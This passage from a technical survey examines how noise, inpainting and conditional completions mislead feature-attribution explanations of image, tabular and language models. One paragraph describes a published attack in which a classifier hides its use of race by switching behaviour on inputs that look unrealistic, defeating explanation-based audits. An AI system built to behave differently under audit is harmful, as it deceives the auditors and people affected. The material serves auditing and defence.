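A score can fall because the removed features carried information or because the replacement values disturbed the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these causes by training new models on the altered images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an existing ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks of the same design, trained on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, so most of the original network's loss of accuracy came from the unfamiliar inputs.

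Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test of explanations called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation. They compared 18 variants of explanation methods on three datasets, training five networks for each variant and each share of removed pixels. The basic gradient methods did no better than a random ranking, but two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

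A simulation with 16 features, only four of them informative, showed why retraining can matter. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, which made this useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all twelve uninformative features were gone.

But retraining changes the model. Suppose the original classifier uses only the ship, and ships and water always appear together. If an analyst removes the ship feature and retrains, the new classifier can use water and remain perfectly accurate. The ship would then appear not to matter, although the original classifier depended on nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and look for a sharp drop in accuracy once the last redundant feature is removed. Even so, ROAR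 measures partly what the data contain and partly what the model uses.

Another flaw is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. For example, if the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right, a hole on the left reveals the class even though the object is gone. They trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, for images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

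Rong and colleagues made the removed pixels harder to recognise by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones. When removed pixels were instead replaced by a fixed colour, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new replacement, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed much better, as the correlations for the two orders of removal rose from 0.15 and 0.09 to 0.84 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining from their own test, ROAD, which takes about 1% of the computing time needed with retraining.

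The ROAD test did not fully solve the problem. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring an explanation or enlarging its highlighted areas usually lowers accuracy in the test, which counts as a better score. These changes add no information about the model, so the better score must come from the shape of the mask.

### Masks that create features

When kept pixels stand out from the noise around them, their outline becomes part of the input. Suppose a photograph shows a small cat against a large black background. A search for a kept set could choose a cat-shaped piece of the background instead of the cat. Once noise surrounds that piece, every completion shows the silhouette of a black cat. If the classifier recognises the silhouette as a cat, the distortion is low even though the explanation highlights an empty part of the photograph.

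RDE is especially prone to this error because it searches for a set that keeps the score stable, whatever the reason. There are more than 10^128 ways to keep 100 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so the search has many chances to find a shape that happens to keep the score stable. The Shapley value is less prone to it because it averages over all sets, and a random selection of pixels rarely forms a recognisable shape.

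The clearest example comes from 2021 experiments in which four versions of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm explained a photograph of a bird. Wäldchen and colleagues reproduce the resulting masks in their Connect Four study. Each mask forms a bird's head that is not in the photograph, which they call a "superstimulus", an artificial pattern that triggers the classifier at least as well as a real one. A simpler explanation based on the classifier's gradient did not contain the extra head.

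The noise in this case was a Gaussian fitted to the training data, so the problem is not limited to uniform noise. It arises because the replacement values do not depend on the kept ones. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that true conditional completion would prevent the effect, because it would usually fill the area around black pixels with more black, and the outline would disappear.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, measured how often masks invent edges. Their hallucination score is

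HS = (number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the original image) / (number of edge pixels in the original image).

If the original has 1,000 edge pixels and the masked image has 200 new ones, the score is 0.2. This score was computed for four kinds of mask on 500 random ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet18. Two kinds selected pixels, one freely and one under strong smoothness constraints. A third selected wavelet coefficients, as CartoonX does, and the fourth selected shearlet coefficients, which capture edges in many directions.

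Free pixel masks had extremely high scores for invented edges. In one case, the mask added a nonexistent barn to a photograph of a real barn. Smooth masks scored close to zero. Wavelet and shearlet masks scored slightly higher than smooth ones on average, but their worst scores were far lower than those of the free masks. At a score of about 0.01, very few invented edges are visible.

Kolek and colleagues also measured how much of the class score each explanation preserved relative to how much image information it kept. When they measured information by entropy, the free pixel masks scored highest. An explanation can therefore do very well on the objective behind RDE because it contains something that is not in the image.

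The hallucination score depends on the edge detector. It is computed from the masked image without noise, so it does not show how the completions look or whether the classifier responds to the new edges. A high score is a reason to inspect an explanation but does not prove the explanation wrong.

### Agents trained on hidden features

Training a model on incomplete inputs should make completions from outside the data distribution unnecessary. The Connect Four study tests this idea on the game's 42-field board. Its networks receive three grids: the first player's pieces, the second player's pieces and the empty fields. To hide a piece's colour, Wäldchen and colleagues set its entry to zero in both players' grids. The third grid still shows that the field is occupied, so the network can choose a legal move.

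They trained one agent with all colours visible, one with up to half hidden and one with up to all hidden. The third agent played worse than the second, winning only 47% of its games against the search program, so they used the second for the main comparison.

One experiment used 500 positions in which an agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The correct explanation was the three pieces that this move completes into a row of four. Shapley values computed with at least half of the colours visible generally identified two or more of these pieces in at least 75% of the positions. Hiding more colours made the results worse, even for the agent trained on boards with every colour hidden. On many boards with most colours hidden, this agent's choice of move was essentially random.

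The cause was the training objective. A player who does not know whose pieces are whose has no clearly best move, but the training did too little to make the network spread its probability evenly over the options. Meaningful scores therefore require both familiar inputs and training that defines a sensible output when information is missing. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest rewarding the network more for answering "I don't know" than for answering wrongly.

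The Frank-Wolfe method found the three winning pieces less reliably than Shapley values did. It often selected pieces that led the network to the same move for a different reason. Its search also used partly visible colours, which were absent from the network's training. The network nearly always produced the right move on these boards, but sometimes produced a different one on the final boards, where each colour was either shown or hidden.

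Yet the Frank-Wolfe method finished in the top group of a tournament, alongside two faster techniques, DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation, while the plain gradient did worse. For each move, an explanation method chose half of the colours to reveal, and the agent played using only those. Each pair of methods met in 1,000 games. A small set of features can thus be enough to reproduce a decision even if the model did not originally base the decision on that set.

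### Measurements from 2026

Newer architectures have not made the problem disappear. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* measures it on medical data with a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B and XGBoost, a widely used method for tables. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often a model predicts each class c after random removal of features and how often it does so on complete inputs:

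KL(p_removed, p_full) = Σ p_removed(c) ln( p_removed(c) / p_full(c) ).

If a model predicts "healthy" for half of the complete scans but for 90% of the incomplete ones, the KL divergence between the two prediction distributions is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2) ≈ 0.37. Such a shift may be partly reasonable, since hiding a tumour should make "healthy" more likely. But in the brain scans, the shift towards "healthy" persisted even when the central patches most likely to contain the tumour stayed visible.

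Retraining on incomplete inputs reduced the bias to below 0.03 on three image datasets and below 0.01 on three tabular datasets. For the language model, a bias of 0.17 and 0.15 remained on two sets of medical exam questions. In a model with two equally common classes, 0.17 corresponds to a shift from 50:50 to about 78:22. More realistic replacements gave inconsistent results. Using XGBoost's built-in support for missing values increased the bias on two of the tabular datasets.

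The proposed remedy adjusts the model's class scores, z → Wz + b, so that predictions on incomplete inputs match those on the complete ones. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. However, because the correction is fitted to keep predictions the same even when the features behind them are gone, it could hide a loss of evidence. The explanation also describes the corrected model instead of the original.

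These experiments used black patches, a placeholder word and column averages, so they do not directly test uniform noise. Neither does much of the work on text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) criticises LIME's random masking of words because it often produces ungrammatical and implausible sentences. It instead uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text, which gave more stable explanations than random changes did.

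Unnatural text can distort explanations of language models in two opposite ways. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that it may trigger unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. Every word whose removal leads to a refusal would then look important. The model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the text. Removing a relevant passage then leaves the answer unchanged, so the passage looks unimportant.

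### Warning signs

A quick check is to run the model on several hundred completions that keep none of the original input. If the model assigns most of them to one class with high confidence, every explanation partly measures what it takes to change that prediction. Similar scores across draws don't rule out this problem, because noise images have almost the same brightness and texture.

The analyst should also look at individual completions at several sizes of kept set. Confidence normally falls as evidence is removed. If the model stays highly confident when a person can no longer recognise anything, or switches confidently between unrelated classes, it may be responding to the noise. The mean score can hide such switching, so the analyst should also check the spread of scores.

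An analyst can test a completion by adding noise to a region that should not matter. If the score falls as much as it does when noise is added to the object, as in the ptarmigan photograph, the drops do not identify what is relevant. The model may still have a good reason to use the background, so the analyst needs a second kind of replacement to distinguish this from an effect of the noise. An explanation that does no better than a random ranking in a removal test is another bad sign, though the test may be at fault.

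Jagged masks are suspect, especially when they consist of scattered pixels or have outlines that follow no edge in the original image. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi noticed such artefacts in 2017 and responded by forcing masks to be smooth. But a smooth mask cannot separate a thin relevant line from the irrelevant texture around it. Looking at several completions will often show whether the mask has created a new shape.

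The four classifiers at the start of this section would pass most of these checks, because their outputs are always 0 or 1 on both real and unreal inputs, and there is no mask that could look strange. In tabular data, the only sign may be that the completions contain combinations of values that don't occur in the data.

### How defenders of noise reply

Some defenders of noise accept that it produces inputs unlike the data, and restrict the mask instead. Kolek and colleagues deliberately use the same kind of noise in their shearlet method as in CartoonX. They prove that masking the shearlet coefficients of an idealised continuous image cannot create new edges. The theorem covers only the kept part of the image, and real images are made of pixels, but the low hallucination scores suggest that it holds approximately in practice. The method takes about five times as long as smooth pixel masks.

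Another defence of uninformative completions is that a strange response to noise is still a fact about the model. If a classifier labels static as a crossword puzzle, the explanation method did not cause that behaviour. As with the corner pixels of MNIST, this defence is stronger when the goal is to find hidden sensitivities than when it is to explain one photograph's label.

Defenders of uninformative completions also argue that realistic ones can hide relevant features. Kolek and colleagues rejected inpainting because a good inpainting model can restore a relevant part of the image after the mask has deleted it. The classifier's score then stays high, and the explanation omits a feature the classifier relied on.

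## How data-adapted completions carry dataset correlations into the explanation

Data-adapted completions give the model inputs that resemble its training data, which answers the main objection to noise. To produce them, the analyst has to predict the removed features from the kept ones, and a good prediction uses every correlation in the dataset. Some of those correlations may be the shortcuts the analyst hopes to find in the classifier.

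### Conditional completion for tables

The simplest conditional method fits a multivariate normal distribution to the data, with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. Given the kept features S, the removed features R are again normally distributed, with

mean: μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S),

covariance: Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR.

Suppose income and loan size, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.8, and the analyst keeps an income of 2. The replacement loan sizes then have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Loan size exceeds 1 in 84% of these draws, compared with 16% of unconditional draws.

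Real tabular data rarely follow a normal distribution, so an analyst may prefer to copy the removed features from records whose kept features are close to those of the input, giving closer records more weight. Aas and colleagues tested both this approach and fitting a normal distribution. Close matches become harder to find as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features have only 1,024 combinations, so a few thousand records can supply many exact matches, but thirty such features have more than a billion combinations.

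Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, developed two methods for larger problems. One is generative and uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a record into a few numbers and a decoder turns such numbers back into a record. A second encoder is trained to predict a probability distribution over the compressed numbers from the kept features alone. To complete an input, the analyst samples from this distribution and decodes the result.

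The other method is supervised and produces no completions at all. It trains a network g to predict the model's score from the kept features, with a placeholder value for the removed ones, by minimising the average of

(f(x) − g(x_S))².

The conditional mean score minimises this error, so g learns the conditional v(S) directly. The analyst has to train a new g for every model, whereas one generative model can be used for all classifiers that use the same data. However, the supervised method needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision. RDE also depends on the spread of the scores, so it would need another network to predict the squared score.

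Frye and colleagues compared the methods by the average squared difference between the score on the full input and the estimated v(S). Their baseline replaced the removed features with values from a random record.

| Dataset | Random records | Generative method | Supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish measurements) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
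| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

Even a perfect method leaves some error, because the kept features do not fully determine the score. On the drug data, where exact matches allowed a direct calculation, the lowest attainable error was 0.0436, so the supervised method was close to optimal. But this comparison, like Aas and colleagues' tests, uses conditional values as the standard, so it can't show whether to use them.

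In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all features lay near 0 or all lay near 1. In the rest, the first five features lay near the opposite value from the other fifteen. A model learned to detect these outliers without error, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank its first five features highest. Explanations that used values from random records failed this test a quarter of the time when the data contained little noise, and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Explanations that used conditional values failed far less often. Combining features from a point near 0 and a point near 1 creates an outlier, so the unconditional completions contained many anomalies absent from the original data. Uniform noise would break the same correlations, although the experiment did not include it.

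### Inpainting for images, sound and radio maps

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) filled removed pixels with a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN learns to fill holes by training against a second network that distinguishes its output from real photographs. Like RDE, their method searches for a small region that keeps the class score high. They compared the GAN with simpler replacements, including noise made from uniform colours and a Gaussian.

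They evaluated the explanations on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cropped each photograph to a box around the highlighted region, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the class probability, so lower is better. Explanations made with noise scored 0.728, and those made with the GAN scored −0.021. For a box that covers half the image, these scores correspond to class probabilities of 0.24 and 0.51. The crop contains only real pixels, so the test has no built-in bias towards the GAN.

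The GAN did worse than noise when the highlighted box had to match a box people had drawn around the object, missing in 57.0% of photographs compared with 50.8%. Chang and colleagues reply that a classifier may need only part of an object, or some of its surroundings, so a good explanation need not fill the box people drew. This is reasonable, but it also means neither test shows which explanations are more faithful to the classifier.

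*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) added an inpainting model to three existing methods: a patch that slides across the image, LIME, and a search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the classifier's score. The inpainting model was trained on the same dataset as the classifier, either ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scenes. On ImageNet, localisation error fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for the sliding patch, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME and from 24.4% to 24.0% for the search. These modest gains are over the original versions, which used grey or blurred replacements rather than noise.

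The effect on LIME's completions was larger. Among 100,000 images with grey regions, the classifier assigned about a fifth to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a kind of mushroom. With inpainting, its predictions spread almost evenly over the classes.

In a test on 1,000 photographs of birds, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced each bird with one of four fillings, including noise, and checked whether a classifier still gave the correct class. It was correct for 26.4% of the blurred birds, 13.3% of the grey ones, 8.9% of the inpainted ones and 4.4% of those replaced with noise. By this measure, noise removed the evidence more thoroughly than inpainting. But noise may also have prevented the classifier from using clues in the background, and the test can't separate that effect from the removal of the bird.

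*In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* also applies inpainting to audio, to explain a classifier that recognises musical instruments from single notes. An inpainting network fills in missing parts of a note's spectrum, which has a magnitude and a phase at each frequency. For one guitar note, the explanation marked frequencies from 30 to 60 hertz, where only guitars have a characteristic slope. Over all guitar notes, phase was far more important than magnitude, and for strings it was the other way round. The paper does not compare inpainting with noise, and its inpainting network had not fully converged.

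The same study explains a model that estimates radio signal strength across a city from the transmitter positions, a map with some buildings missing, and scattered measurements. In one case, the model correctly drew a radio shadow behind a building that was missing from its map. To find out why, the researchers replaced measurements with the predictions of a second model, which received the map and the transmitter positions but no measurements. The explanation marked measurements inside the shadow. When they filled in only 2.5% of the removed measurements this way and set the rest to zero, the explanation also marked measurements just in front of the building.

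### How a correlation gets back into the input

Wäldchen and colleagues use the ship example to describe how inpainting can hide a fault:

1. Almost every ship in a dataset is on water, and a classifier learns to recognise ships by looking for water.
2. An inpainting model learns from the same photographs that ships have water around them.
3. The analyst keeps the ship and removes everything else, and the inpainting model paints water around it.
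4. The classifier detects the painted water and answers "ship".
5. The score has hardly changed, so the distortion is low and the ship alone appears sufficient.

The analyst concludes that the classifier recognises ships, although it would give the same answer for an empty sea.

Their other example is a classifier that recognises horses by a source tag, a line of text that credits the photographer or agency. If such tags are common on the dataset's horse photographs, the inpainting model can learn to add one whenever an image shows a horse. Unlike the link between ships and water, the link between horses and tags exists only because of how someone collected the photographs.

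Kolek and colleagues illustrate why they rejected inpainting for CartoonX with a hypothetical GAN that always paints a car when the visible part of the image shows a traffic light. If the explanation leaves out the car, the analyst cannot tell whether the classifier ignores cars or the GAN put one back. In a book chapter from the same year, Kolek and colleagues present inpainting as a way to avoid unrealistic completions, so the same group's choice depends on which error it wants to prevent.

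Methods that deliberately use generated patches also depend on predictability. In Yi and colleagues' method, a region gets a high value only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. Single pixels are so predictable that they would get almost no credit, which is why Yi and colleagues remove patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The value a region gets can therefore change with the patch size even though the classifier stays the same.

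The same problem arises when the analyst searches for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score. If only the water is removed, the inpainting model uses the ship as context and fills the water back in. The analyst has to remove the ship as well to lower the score, so the explanation highlights both, but the ship is included only because it lets the inpainting model restore the water.

Newer generators still carry this risk. Diffusion models, which produce images by gradually turning noise into a picture, are now used for much of what GANs were used for in the early studies. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) notes that inpainting with such models inevitably reproduces spurious correlations from their training data.

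Language models can do the same with text. Suppose a classifier scores job applications by their pronouns, and an analyst removes "she" and "her" from a reference letter but keeps the first name, Anna. A fluent language model will usually put the same pronouns back, so the score stays the same and the pronouns seem irrelevant. LIME-LLM fills gaps with a language model, which avoids ungrammatical sentences but does not prevent this error.

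### Why the most useful shortcuts are the easiest to hide

The earlier ship-and-water calculation extends to correlations of any strength. Suppose an object appears in half of all photographs, and a cue appears in a share q of the photographs with the object and a share 1 − q of those without it. A classifier that uses only the cue then detects the object with accuracy q. If the analyst keeps the object and removes the cue from a photograph that shows both, a correct conditional completion restores the cue with probability q, so the distortion is (1 − q)/2. Uniform completion restores the cue half the time, whatever q is.

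| Accuracy of the classifier that uses only the cue (q) | Distortion with only the object kept, conditional completion | Same, uniform completion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 98% | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Training rewards accuracy, so a classifier is most likely to adopt a shortcut that works for nearly every photograph in the dataset. Conditional completion hides that shortcut best, because the correlation that makes the shortcut accurate also lets the generator restore the feature the classifier uses. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore warn that this approach will miss exactly the important cases. An ordinary accuracy test on photographs from the same dataset also misses the fault, since the shortcut works there too.

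The explanation can leave out the source tag only if the tag is common on horse photographs, or if something else in the kept part of the image, such as an agency's typical border, indicates that the tag is there. If only a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, a correct completion would restore it a fifth of the time. The distortion would be 0.4, so the horse alone would clearly not be sufficient.

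A deterministic generator can worsen this problem. Yi and colleagues point out that the GAN used by Chang and colleagues produces only one filling per hole. If a generator always chooses the most likely filling, it restores the cue whenever q is above 50%. The distortion is then zero even for a cue that is only 60% accurate, whereas a correct conditional completion would give 0.20.

Inpainting can still reveal a cue if the generator cannot predict it from the rest of the image. One of Chang and colleagues' photographs shows a tench, a freshwater fish, in a net. Their explanation highlighted part of the net, and they suggest that the classifier uses it as context. Presumably the GAN did not add a net when given only the fish, so the search had to keep some of the real one.

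### Errors that better generators would fix

Poor completions can also make an explanation misleading. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainting model had learned to fill holes with plausible background. When they kept only a bird and had the model fill in everything around it, the background contained feathers and beaks copied from the bird. Such errors are a particular problem for RDE, because the generator must fill in most of the image when the kept set is small.

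Agarwal and Nguyen therefore recommend removing the object and letting the model continue the background, which is closer to what it was trained to do. Chang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after finding that searching for a region to remove produced more artefacts than searching for a region to keep. They suspect that lowering the score of one class is too easy, because a change towards any of the other 999 classes is enough.

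Feathers copied into the sky can keep the score high, just as restored water around a ship can. The feathers are a mistake by the standard of the data, and a person can see them, whereas a correct completion should contain the water. Chang and colleagues expect their explanations to improve as generative models improve. Better models should stop copying feathers, but they will also restore the water more reliably.

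A check from medical imaging shows why the two problems need different tests. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, explained a classifier that detects masses in mammograms. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that it gives a random scan with a mass a higher score than a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.89 on the original scans, 0.88 when they inpainted random parts of healthy tissue, and 0.83 when they inpainted masses. Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, repeated the healthy-tissue check on chest X-rays, where the AUC went from 0.89 to 0.88.

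These results indicate that the inpainting itself hardly disturbed the classifiers. They do not rule out hidden cues, because a generator that perfectly restored a cue would also leave the AUC unchanged.

### How much evidence there is

The evidence that inpainting hides shortcuts is mostly illustrative. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the ship example with a drawing and support the horse example with an argument, and the GAN that paints cars is hypothetical. The 2026 paper on diffusion models supports one step of the mechanism, that generators pick up spurious correlations, but it is about generating data, not explaining classifiers. None of these works reports how often an inpainted explanation misses a shortcut that a classifier is known to use.

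Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict from 13 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when the entry for sex was switched. The resulting network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate.

The overall Shapley value for sex dropped to zero in the second network with values from random records, but was similar for both networks with the generative method. The generator had learned how sex relates to the other features, so the method credited sex even in a network that had learned to ignore it.

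Frye and colleagues count this as a success because the predictions hardly changed and they consider the second network as biased as the first. Sundararajan and Najmi's worry about false alarms in fairness audits also applies here. Either way, the experiment measures how dataset correlations enter an explanation through a learned generator, though it uses tabular data and Shapley values rather than an image and a kept set.

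### When the correlation belongs in the explanation

Defenders of conditional completion can reply that it accurately measures what the kept features predict. Frye and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal model, whose scores equal the true class probabilities. For such a model, v(S) is the probability of the class given the kept features.

Frye and colleagues tested the idea on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether someone had taken LSD based on their use of ten other drugs. They then trained 1,024 separate forests, one for each subset of the ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages closely matched the original forest's conditional Shapley values, but not its unconditional ones.

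The match supports the reply but also shows its drawback. The 1,024 forests produced nearly the same values without using the original forest, so the values contain little information specific to it. The values are also accurate only for the dataset. If the source tags come from one agency's archive, "the horse is sufficient" may no longer hold when the classifier is applied to other photographs.

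Another reply is that the generator need not be trained on the classifier's data. A generator trained on much broader data would rarely add a source tag to a picture of a horse, so removing the tag would change the classifier's score and reveal that it relies on the tag. *DDB* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion in a related way, to create examples of feature combinations that a biased dataset lacks. The method has to filter out some generated images because they do not show the intended features.

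Training the generator on broader data helps with the quirks of a single dataset, but less with correlations that also hold in the world. Ships are usually on water in any large collection of photographs, so the generator would still fill in water around them. Its completions may also differ from the classifier's training data in style or quality, which brings back some of the uncertainty about inputs unlike that data.

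Narrower training can work better when the analyst knows what the generator must not restore. Major and colleagues trained their inpainting model only on healthy mammograms, so it had no examples of masses to imitate. On scans of 576 by 448 pixels, the regions they marked were on average 137 pixels from expert-annotated masses, compared with 144 to 200 pixels for two standard methods, depending on the threshold. The radio model benefited from a similar restriction, because the second model had no measurements and no record of the missing building and so could not restore the building's shadow. But a generator trained on healthy scans could still restore a shortcut unrelated to masses, such as a scanner's markings.

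### How to find a hidden cue

The most direct test is to look at the completions and record what they contain. If 49 out of 50 contain water, low distortion is almost no evidence about whether the classifier relies on water. The analyst can sort the completions by whether they contain water and compare the scores. With 500 completions of the ship photograph and a 98% correlation, about ten should have no water. Averaging over all 500 hides the difference between a classifier that relies on water, which changes its answer in all ten, and one that relies on the ship, which changes its answer in none.

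This test works only if the analyst suspects the cue, or at least notices it, and the generator sometimes leaves it out. It also needs completions to inspect, which the supervised method of Frye and colleagues does not produce. That method can contain the same correlations, but the analyst cannot detect them by looking for painted water.

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a cue in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) plants one for a different purpose. A classifier learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training photographs, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A standard heatmap of such a mistake could not reveal the cause, because the patch was not in the test photograph. To test an inpainting method, researchers should therefore explain photographs that contain the patch.

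The experiment would also need two generators, one trained on the photographs with patches and one on the same photographs without them. If the patch appears in the explanation only with the second generator, the first one has hidden it. Repeating this with the patch on 60%, 80% and 98% of the sheep photographs would show how strong the correlation has to be before the patch disappears from the explanation, which the ship and horse examples don't measure.

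For a finished classifier with an unknown fault, the analyst can change the replacement instead. A region that matters under noise but not under inpainting may be a hidden cue, or the noise itself may have disturbed the classifier, as in the ptarmigan photograph. Trying several realistic replacements can distinguish these explanations. For the ship, these could be sand, concrete and grass in place of the water. If the score falls for all three but stays high for a different stretch of water, the classifier probably relies on water. If it falls only for noise, the noise is the more likely cause. Edited images can contain artefacts too, so real photographs of ships in dry docks are better evidence where they exist.

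## Choosing a distribution, testing the choice and reporting it

Uninformative and data-adapted completions fail in different ways, so an analyst can choose the distribution that fits the question, repeat the explanation with a very different one, and investigate the features on which the two explanations disagree.

### Matching the distribution to the purpose

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, write that people hope to use explanations to check a model or its data, make scientific discoveries, and learn what to change. They object that popular methods come without a definition of which of these purposes they serve, so there is no standard for judging whether an explanation is correct.

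An analyst auditing a model for a forbidden or spurious cue should start with uniform completion, which gives no credit to features the model doesn't use and prevents dataset correlations or common values from hiding the cue. For images, the analyst should also try several realistic replacements, because uniform noise may itself disturb the model.

However, a dishonest developer can exploit unconditional completions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2020. The classifier uses race to make decisions on realistic inputs, but switches to a harmless feature when a built-in detector flags the input as unrealistic. Most unconditional completions trigger this switch, so race appears irrelevant. An auditor who suspects such an attack needs completions that the detector won't flag.

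Draws from the records of comparable people are usually more useful for explaining a decision to the person affected. A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the bank treated them differently from others, and the analyst has to decide who the others are. Suppose the applicant scores 0.3, while all applicants average 0.5 and approved ones average 0.8. The Shapley values add up to −0.2 if the applicant is compared with all applicants and −0.5 if compared with approved ones. If the applicant instead asks what to change, the analyst should make realistic changes to the application and rerun the model.

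Conditional completion is the better starting point for learning about the world from data, but neither kind of completion is enough. Haufe and colleagues show this with suppressor variables, which improve a prediction although they are unrelated to the outcome. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model needs age to correct the blood pressure reading.

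For example, suppose the reading is Y + A, where Y is the part related to the disease and A is the part due to age. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The model subtracts A from the reading to recover Y. A young patient with Y = 1 and A = −1 has a reading of 0, which is average across all patients but high for their age, and the model outputs 1. With unconditional draws from the data, age has a Shapley value of 1 and the reading has a value of 0. With conditional draws, each has a value of ½.

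Both results correctly show that the model depends on age, but a researcher who concluded that age is a risk factor would be wrong. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can keep one feature at a time and measure how much the conditional mean score varies across patients. The reading alone accounts for half of the variance in the output, and age alone accounts for none.

### Comparing two distributions

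Whatever the purpose, the analyst should use at least one uninformative and one data-adapted distribution. Uniform noise is better paired with an inpainting model than with a Gaussian fitted to the training data, because it shares fewer weaknesses with the inpainting model. Uniform noise and the fitted Gaussian are both unconditional, so both can make a cat-shaped piece of background stand out as a silhouette.

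Everything else should stay the same. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two explanations use the same model score and the same features, and measuring the sampling error of each, before treating a disagreement as real. With 740 draws per kept set, for instance, two estimates of the same mean score can differ by 0.1 through chance alone. The analyst should fix a threshold for "relevant" before looking at the results. Each feature then has one of four outcomes:

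| Relevant under noise | Relevant under data-adapted completion | What it can mean | Test to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the feature, and the rest of the input does not predict it well. Or both kinds of completion disturb the model. | Change the feature in a real input, or find real inputs without it |
| Yes | No | The generator restores the feature. Or the noise disturbs the model. | Inspect the completions, then try realistic replacements that lack the feature |
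| No | Yes | The model ignores the feature, but the generator uses it to restore another one. Or the noise hides a real effect. | Change only this feature and rerun the model |
| No | No | The model ignores the feature. Or another feature can take its place. | Remove it together with related features |

The classifier that detects ships by looking for water can produce two of these outcomes in one photograph, with water relevant only under noise and the ship only under data-adapted completion. Editing the ship out while leaving the water in place does not change the score, which shows that the classifier does not rely on the ship.

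Noise can also hide a real effect, as with the classifier that outputs 1 only if the average brightness is above 0.6. For a dark photograph, uniform noise almost never changes the output, so nothing seems relevant. Completions made from real photographs are sometimes bright enough to change it. The data-adapted result is correct here, since brightening the photograph does change the output.

When a feature is relevant only under noise, the analyst can try a third distribution, filling the gap with the same feature from a random record or with a patch from a random photograph. These values are realistic but do not depend on the kept features. If the feature stays relevant, strange replacement values probably did not cause its relevance, and a hidden cue becomes more likely. If it is no longer relevant, the noise may have disturbed the model, or the feature's value may be very common in the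 data.

A feature that RDE marks as relevant under neither distribution may still affect the classifier's output, because another feature can replace it. If a classifier outputs 1 for a ship or for water, RDE needs to keep only one of them. The analyst can exclude the feature it kept and run the search again. If the other feature now appears, the two can replace each other.

### Restricting completions to realistic inputs

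Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws the removed features without regard to the kept ones, but counts only completions that fall inside a region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(y) | y in Z ].

The analyst discards the completions that a detector rejects and averages the scores of the rest. The detector can be an estimate of the data's probability density with a cut-off, or a classifier trained to distinguish real records from scrambled ones. If it accepts one draw in 50, getting 740 usable completions takes about 37,000 draws.

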